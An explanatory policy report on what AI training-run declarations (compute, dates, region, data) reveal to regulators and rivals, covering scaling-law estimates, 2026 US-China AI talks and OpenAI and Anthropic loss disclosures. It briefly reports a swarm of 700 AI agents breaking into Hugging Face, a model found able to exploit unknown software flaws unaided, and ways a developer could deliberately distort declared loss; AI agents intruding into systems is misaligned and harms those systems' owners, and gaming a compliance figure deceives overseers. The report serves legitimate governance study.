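# What AI training-run declarations reveal about national and company plans

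## What is a training-run declaration, and who would see it?

A training-run declaration is a formal report in which a company or a state tells a regulator, an international body or the public about a planned, current or finished large AI training run. It includes a few facts about the run, such as the amount of computation and the start date. It is meant to show that the developer is following a rule, or to avoid surprising other governments. But the same facts can help a rival work out how strong the next model may be, when it will arrive and what it is for.

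### Runs, FLOP and thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. A model contains a very large set of numbers. During the run, thousands of specialised chips process examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months.

People usually measure a training run's size by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. One operation, such as a single multiplication, is one FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which people often write as "FLOPS", so the two are easy to confuse.

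The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about three billion years to do 7.8 × 10^26 calculations.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and California sets one at 10^26. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

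### One declaration, used throughout

Real declarations of frontier runs rarely become public in full, so this report's running example is invented. In it, an American company files a declaration a month before training begins.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Total compute | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Duration | 90 days |
| Start date | 1 March 2027 |
| Region | US Midwest |
| Data categories | Public web text; computer code; licensed scientific papers; protein and genome sequences; text written by other AI models |

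The company is the declarer. Anyone entitled to see the form is a recipient.

A recipient can work out facts that aren't among the form's five entries. Dividing the total compute by the 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days gives almost exactly 10^20 operations per second, which is the average speed the company expects its machines to sustain over the run. The form also has no field for an end date, but a 90-day run that starts on 1 March finishes on 29 May, and a competitor planning its own launch would care more about the end date than the start date.

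A declaration gives its recipient two kinds of information. The compliance signal is what the recipient needs to judge whether the declarer has followed a rule. Collateral inference is anything else the recipient can work out from the declaration, either alone or combined with other sources.

The rule determines which field carries the compliance signal. If any run above 10^26 FLOP must undergo a safety review, the signal is the word "above". If all runs are capped at 10^27, it is "below". Neither rule requires the exact figure, 7.8. If a rule required thirty days' notice, the signal would be the start date, and the compute would be unnecessary. If a treaty restricted training on genetic data, the signal would be in the last row of the table, which is unnecessary under the other rules. So no field is harmless or sensitive in itself, and anyone who designs the form before the rule is settled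 will tend to ask for too much.

Counting all collateral inference also overstates the damage, because a rival may already have photographed the building from orbit or read about the chip order in the financial press. A declaration harms the declarer only through marginal leakage, meaning what the rival learns from the form that it could not have learned otherwise.

### Four circles of recipients

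A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A state secret is information that a government protects from disclosure by law because it judges that release would harm national security or other vital state interests. The compute figure on the invented form could be both, and the company and the government might disagree about who may see it.

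The smallest audience is the **national regulator**. It can demand the records behind the form and punish a false entry, and the law usually binds its officials to confidentiality. The figure 7.8 × 10^26 would harm the declarer mainly if it got out of the agency, for example because an official took a job with a competitor, an intruder copied the files, or a court ordered the release of a document. Most declarers can accept that risk, since they already trust regulators with tax returns and product-safety files.

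An **international secretariat** would be a permanent staff that collects declarations from many countries. None exists for AI training runs, though several draft treaties would create one. Its employees would come from the member states, including states that compete with the declarer. Its archive would hold every declarer's forms together, so a single breach would reveal the whole field's plans. But a secretariat could confirm to other countries that a run complied without giving them the declared figure, which no national regulator can do credibly.

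If declarations go to **other states**, a rival government receives the form by design, without any accident or theft. It can combine the five fields with what it learns from satellites, export records and its intelligence service, and act on the result. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a Chinese developer entered a location outside China in the region field, an export-control official could treat as a lead what a safety official would see as background.

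The widest circle is the **public**, which includes competitors, investors, journalists and criminals. Once a figure is published, nobody can take it back, and it generally stops being a trade secret. The public also includes the people best placed to catch a false declaration, such as independent researchers and former employees, whom the other three circles mostly leave out.

The harm from disclosure only roughly increases with each wider circle. For a company whose closest competitor is in the same city, publication is the serious loss, and a confidential note to a foreign ministry may do it little harm unless the ministry passes the note to firms in its own country. For a defence ministry that worries about one particular adversary, most of the damage is done once that adversary has the figure, and telling the rest of the world adds little.

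### What exists at the end of 2026

The EU and some US states require developers to report on large models, but no international rule requires anyone to declare a training run. The closest international arrangement, between the United States and China, does not cover such declarations.

The idea of an official AI dialogue came up when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, but the two sides did not formalise it then (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By September the mood was poor. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, which China called groundless. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national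 security. Bessent's stated reason was the value of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted those New York talks, held during a round of trade negotiations, as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. At the end of Xi's state visit that week, the governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost clause for clause, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Another small difference turned out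 to matter, as Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" while Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

An incident channel, unlike a declaration, is used when something has gone wrong. Lim and Kok mention a case from July 2026 in which a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. An event like that might warrant a call. But if the run on the invented form went smoothly from March to May, neither government would have a reason to call, and the other side might not hear of the model until its release.

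Few terms have been set, even for incidents. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still gave no threshold for a reportable incident, no staffing for the channel and no procedure after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. Earlier direct lines between the two capitals have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

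The arrangement also leaves out companies, as Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok. Their absence is awkward for incidents, but it would make declarations unworkable, because the developers are the ones who know the five facts on the form.

In a speech in early November, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews's summary in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Exchanging test methods is closer to a declaration than an incident alert is, but a country can share how it tests its models without revealing which ones it is training. China's public summary did not list testing. On 10 November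 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said each side had heard the other's perspective in conversations "at a technical level", but he had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later the governments had still not named a date for the exchange.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel. Bessent brought home one concrete result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*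 (2026).

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the promised session took place. The technical conversations that Rubio mentioned may have been the session, or it may have been delayed. The leaders next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nothing public from November commits either country to tell the other about a training run.

### The dispute

Those who favour more openness argue that a cautious planner who does not know the size of a rival's next training run will assume it is large. If two governments both do this, each will race to match a run the other may not be planning. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument for the incident channel, telling Lim and Kok that it could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when the danger is miscalculation. He adds that governments could set it up before they trust each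 other, and that it requires only an admission of shared vulnerability. The invented form would apply the same logic outside emergencies by stating a planned run's maximum size and start date.

The opposing worry is that a number that rules out the worst case also gives rivals a target. A laboratory that learns of a 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP run due to end on 29 May knows whom it has to catch, roughly how much computing power it needs and how long it has. Governments do see safety exchanges as a way to learn about rivals. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued in July 2026 for renewed talks with Beijing, partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could cite the same argument as a reason to stay silent. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution,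 suggests in the EconoTimes article on the November talks that the two countries start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Whether a training-run declaration could qualify depends on how much its five fields would tell a rival that it doesn't already know.

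## What does declared compute reveal about a model?

A rival can use the 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP on the invented form to estimate how many chips the run needs and what it will cost, and to narrow down the size of the model. The model's capability is much harder to estimate, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest that compute has become a weaker guide to it.

### Chips and cost

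A run's total compute is the product of four quantities:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into training, and it is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A chip with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40% delivers 10^15 FLOP per second. To average 10^20 FLOP per second for 90 days, the company needs about 100,000 such chips.

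The rival has to guess the chip's peak speed and utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the company would need about 133,000 chips. With an older chip that peaks at 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, it would need 250,000. But few companies make chips suited to runs of this size, and they publish the peak speeds, which narrows the range of plausible guesses.

A FLOP total also doesn't show which number format the developer chose. Chips calculate faster but less precisely when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of frontier training runs on the forum LessWrong, wrote in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that 8-bit numbers usually double the speed of older Nvidia chips but make the newer Rubin chips 4.4 times faster. If a run needed 100,000 Rubin chips in 16-bit format, about 23,000 could do the same number of operations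 in 8-bit format at the same utilisation.

The cost of the run depends on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the run takes about 217 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $650 million, not counting failed attempts, smaller experiments or salaries.

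That cost estimate doesn't depend on the run lasting 90 days. If the company spread the run over 180 days, it would need half as many chips for twice as long, at the same cost. A rival can therefore estimate the approximate budget from the compute field alone, and needs the duration only to estimate how many chips the company can run at once. With both figures, a competitor that owns 30,000 chips of the same kind can work out that copying the run would take it 300 days instead of 90.

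### The size of the model

The adjustable numbers inside a model are its parameters. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For most language models, the compute of a training run is close to

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them.

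Dividing the declared 7.8 × 10^26 operations by six gives 1.3 × 10^26 for the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). Many values of N and D have that product, so a rival has to assume a ratio between them to estimate either one.

| Assumed tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 trillion | 51 trillion |
| 60 | 1.5 trillion | 88 trillion |
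| 100 | 1.1 trillion | 114 trillion |

The ratio of 20 comes from experiments that DeepMind published in 2022, in which about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, with a similar amount of compute.

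Companies often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it. A company that expects hundreds of millions of users might accept a slightly less efficient training run to lower its running costs for years. The rival therefore has to guess the declarer's business plan to choose a row in the table.

The invented form lists categories of data but no amount. If it also had a field for training tokens, and the company entered 88 trillion, readers could calculate the model's size instead of guessing it. Dividing the declared compute, 7.8 × 10^26, by 6 × 88 trillion gives about 1.5 trillion parameters. Neither the compute nor the token count reveals the size by itself, so an official who checked each field separately for sensitive information could approve both and still reveal the size.

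Even then, the rival would know only part of the model's size if the company had built a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, developers divide much of the model into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N in the formula counts only the active parameters, the ones used for a given token, so the rival could calculate that number from compute and tokens but not the total. If the model used an eighth of its parameters for each token, 1.5 trillion active parameters would mean 12 trillion in total. The active number largely determines how much calculation each answer takes, while the total determines how much memory the company needs to run the model.

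Reinforcement learning complicates the formula too. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Much of the compute goes into producing those attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token instead of six. Developers are not asked on the form how they split compute between the two stages, but if half of the declared 7.8 × 10^26 went to reinforcement learning, the top row of the table would fall from 2.5 trillion parameters to 1.8 trillion.

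Outsiders use declared compute to estimate a model's size and the hardware that trained it. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less. That was lower than many people had assumed. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the announcement he revised this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, and cut his hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

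In the formula, the old parameter count and ratio give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new ones give 7.3 × 10^25, just under the limit McCandlish had announced. But Nesov couldn't work out from an upper limit which of his assumptions had been wrong, so he changed several at once, including the number format and the utilisation. He also made the result fit his estimate of Anthropic's profit margin on running the model. The new numbers could be as wrong as the old ones, though Anthropic's competitors presumably have better data to put into the same calculation.

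### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model improves as its developer adds parameters, data or compute. Improvement is usually measured as a fall in loss.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69. If it was one, the loss is zero. Researchers average this over a large body of text. Some report perplexity instead, which is the same information on another scale. An average loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

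DeepMind's 2022 experiments produced this law:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For the invented run, the predicted loss is 1.774 at 20 tokens per parameter and 1.770 at 100, even though the first model is more than twice as large. Cutting the compute to 10^26 FLOP has a bigger effect, raising the loss to 1.804 at 20 tokens per parameter. A rival that knows the right constants can therefore predict the model's loss fairly well without knowing its size.

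DeepMind's constants probably don't apply to the invented run, which is more than a thousand times larger than Chinchilla's. They describe the data and methods of 2022, and other researchers later fitted the same experiments and got different constants. A developer can fit a scaling law to its own recent runs, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A rival would have to use constants from its own runs and assume that the declarer's methods were about as good.

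Methods differ a lot and change quickly. Nesov estimates that the improvements available to Anthropic in 2026 made each operation worth about three earlier ones. With similar gains, the invented run would do as much as 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP did with older methods, but the form wouldn't show this. Small experiments may not help the rival measure the gap either, because some improvements matter only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts designs make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

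Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, weakens the link further because the new model benefits from computation that someone else declared or that nobody did. The American accusations against six Chinese firms in September 2026 centre on this technique. Companies can also use it in-house, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 learned partly from the pretrained version of its larger Mythos 5. A rival who reads "text written by other AI models" on the invented form can tell that the compute figure may be incomplete, but not by how much.

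Anthropic's figures are the best recent evidence that compute is a poor guide to a model's capability. The invented run would use at least 7.8 times as much compute as most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, but the resulting model wouldn't necessarily be better than any of them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosures, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Compute would still matter enormously to such a developer, but it would use most of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

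Nesov reads the evidence more cautiously. He notes that McCandlish's statement covers "most" of the models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If so, a developer with methods three times as efficient would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. On this reading, a large declared run is still informative because the very best models still require a lot of compute, but the compute needed for any given level of capability keeps falling.

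backslashN, whose post Nesov was answering, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. There is some comfort in it for declarers. If compute tells a regulator less about how dangerous a model may be, it also tells a rival less about how good the model is. The compliance signal and the collateral inference weaken together, except that the rival still learns the budget and the hardware.

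This holds only if the compute figure is the only information available. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it, and a rival that knows both the compute and the test results can estimate how efficient the developer's methods are. A competitor that needed four times as much compute to build an equally good model would know that a large improvement exists and that its own researchers haven't found it. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's disclosure would put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but said the issue was important enough to justify it. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their figures.

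### From loss to capability

A company could skip the first half of this chain by publishing the loss itself. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wanted developers to use loss as a common measure when they set safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Loss would then serve as the compliance signal, a role that laws now give to compute. Pachocki conceded that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

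The post gave the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Two days later the research organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

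If loss translated directly into capability, OpenAI's models should have started to improve much faster at the same time. But METR found no such speedup in two indices that combine many tests, its own and one from the research group Epoch AI.

Kaplan's reply on 4 December helped to explain why. He published Anthropic's loss curve and set both companies' losses beside scores on the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 lists the figures model by model, and a few of them are enough to make his case:

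| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

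The losses are comparable only within each company, because the two companies measured them on different text. The scores are partly comparable across companies, but Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A rival ranking these two models by loss would have wrongly picked GPT-4.5 as the stronger one, and a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3.

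Computation at the time of use is also part of the explanation. Models such as o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so some of their ability depends on how much computation they use when they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. It found no speed-up on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have aimed at such restricted conditions. In a research note of 5 December, METR offered a related hypothesis for its own puzzle, that models differ in how well they use additional output and both indices let them produce a lot of it.

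Loss can still be useful to a rival, particularly one that also knows the model's release date. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss, corrected for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

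Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. About half of the progress, with a likely range of 35% to 75%, would therefore have happened without any improvement in loss. This estimate comes from fitting a small sample of past data, and Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the closed models of companies such as OpenAI. If it does, a rival that knew a model's loss and release date could forecast its capability fairly well, but would underrate newer models if it ignored the date.

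### What outsiders learned

OpenAI's figures revealed a weakness in its recent pretraining that a competitor deciding where to invest would want to know about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that time had come almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

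Much of what the loss curve revealed was already public. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the break METR found coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the product of two years of research. It was also widely known, gw wrote, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in the previous two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed an old problem, applied the research it had accumulated and then quickly scaled up on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, only that others should have to rule it out before taking the break as a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The loss curve leaked less new information than the striking graph suggests, because it mostly added numbers to what attentive competitors already knew.

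The disclosures about unreleased models provided newer information. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. From the rate of improvement METR calculated for OpenAI in 2026, a competitor could estimate that the unreleased model was about ten weeks ahead of the company's own product. Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and Kaplan confirmed that the one with the lowest loss was the strongest in use inside the company. That model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

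Outsiders had already tried to identify Anthropic's unreleased models from much thinner evidence. When METR assessed in the autumn how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it published a chart of AECI scores that identified some models only by labels such as "Model 2". In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of these models had the same dates as public ones and scores within 1.7 points of them, and concluded that each pair came from a single pretraining run. dprkay also guessed from the timing and high score of "Model 4" that it belonged to the Mythos family. These are guesses too, but they were possible because the chart still showed dates and scores. dprkay puts the trend at 29 points a year. At that rate, the 6.9-point lead that Anthropic disclosed in December equals about 12 weeks of progress.

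The December figures were rough and described past models, but they led Nesov, an outsider, to change his estimate for a future run. Anthropic had announced in November that it would delay pretraining its next model until January 2027. Nesov had expected the first large run of that generation to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit format. He now guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit format.

Some of the data may mislead. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would distort comparisons between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. Ord also objects that newer models train more on code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's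 results are some evidence against this, since his estimates changed little whether he used code, web text or other material.

A declarer could also distort its loss on purpose. Kaplan lists several ways to make the figure look worse without harming the finished model, such as changing how training winds down in its last phase or measuring the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. So rivals would learn a great deal about honest declarers from a loss field on the invented form, but might learn little about the others.

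The disclosures left out most of what a competitor would need to copy the models. Knowing that a rival's loss has fallen, for example, doesn't explain how the rival lowered it. Anthropic gave an upper limit on compute for "most" of its 2026 models, and Nesov had to guess which models it meant and how large they were. Anthropic was the company best placed to interpret the curve, but it had no capability score for OpenAI's unreleased model and so couldn't place that model on its own scale.

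Anthropic guarded that kind of knowledge much more closely. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the removals hard even to describe without revealing what they covered, yet Anthropic published its loss curve a month later.

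## What do a run's dates, location and training data reveal?

A competitor can use the dates more easily than the compute figure, because it can plan around a finishing date without estimating anything about the model. The region matters more to a foreign government, which can use it to study how the declarer's country builds and shares its computing power. The data categories can indicate the model's purpose only if they are specific, and the descriptions developers publish today often aren't.

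### From the end of training to launch

After a training run ends, the developer still has to test the model, add safeguards and set aside enough chips to run it before customers can use it. If the declared run covered only pretraining, the developer also has to do all the later training. A rival who knows that the invented run ends on 29 May can therefore estimate the launch date only by guessing how long this work will take.

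Developers rarely announce when training ends, but some evidence exists for four models released in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Last known step before release | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Training reportedly finished in September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | About 5 months |
| Grok 3 | Pretraining finished by early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in internal use on 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 6 weeks |
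| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining reportedly finished by 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days |

The Verge reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.5, then code-named Orion, and planned to release it by December. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the report fake news, and the model came out about two months after the predicted date. Elon Musk announced that Grok 3's pretraining had ended.

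According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relays a report by The Information, Altman told staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model called Spud and expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) appeared 30 days after the report. Greg Brockman confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud, after some outsiders had concluded that it couldn't be because a month seemed too short for the remaining training and tests.

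Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's training, tests and risks, gives the date when staff began to use an early version. They began after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. Knowing every date in the training schedule would not have enabled a rival to predict that decision.

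Adding the gaps in the table to 29 May puts the invented model's launch between 28 June and late October 2027. The company files its form a month before training begins, so a competitor would have almost five months' notice of even the earliest launch date. The gap may have shortened since 2024, which would make such forecasts more precise, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and their gaps are measured from different events.

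Companies also release far more models than they pretrain. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, notes that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. A developer can make several products from one pretrained model by training it further, so several launches may follow a single declared run. If the further training stays below the threshold, the developer can release a new model without a new declaration.

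A foreign government may care more about when a model is first used internally than about when it launches, because a model that can break into operating systems is useful as soon as it works. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its system card. Some government organisations tested the model before release, but others had no official notice. Those others could have used the end date on a declaration to estimate roughly when to expect a new model, but not to learn that it would be good at hacking.

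### Who could use a date

A competitor that expects a strong model between July and October could bring its own launch forward to June, or offer customers a discount for signing year-long contracts in the spring. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that business customers rely on predictable release schedules to plan their own products. Some of them might postpone a purchase if they knew a better model was a few months away, even one from the same supplier.

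Investors would pay for the same information. On 7 April 2026, between the Spud report and the release, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that everything depended on the model for OpenAI. The company had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Once such companies are publicly traded, anyone who learns early that a major run has failed can trade on that information. An agency that collected declarations would probably have to restrict its officials' investments, as financial regulators do.

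Suppliers could use the date to negotiate higher prices. If a cloud provider knows that a customer needs about 100,000 chips from 1 March, it also knows how little time the customer has to find them elsewhere. A shortage of chips would strengthen the provider's position further. In March 2026, computing capacity was scarce enough that OpenAI decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for Spud, according to The Decoder.

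### What a series of declarations adds

Suppose the company on the invented form files two more declarations in 2027, for the same region.

| Start | Duration | Compute | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 29 May 2027 |
| 10 April 2027 | 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 July 2027 |
| 1 December 2027 | 60 days | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 29 January 2028 |

The second run begins 40 days into the first and is exactly the same size. Either the company has another 100,000 chips, or it abandoned the first run and started again. A rival could tell which by waiting to see whether one or two models came out. If the rival also knew from other sources that the company had only one large site, it could infer in April that the first run had failed.

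The company then declares nothing for 145 days. It probably used its chips during that time to serve customers or to run experiments below the threshold, which needn't be declared, though the chips may have been idle. A gap in declarations is therefore weak evidence that a developer is in trouble.

The December run averages about 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP per second, three times the speed of the March run, so the company has added hardware, bought faster chips or switched to a less precise number format. A competitor could use that growth rate to estimate the size of the next run before the company declares it.

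In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives a similar warning about an imagined treaty under which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance. He argues that even a sequence of summary records could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. The declarer also has to consider what a rival might learn years later by analysing the stored records with better AI.

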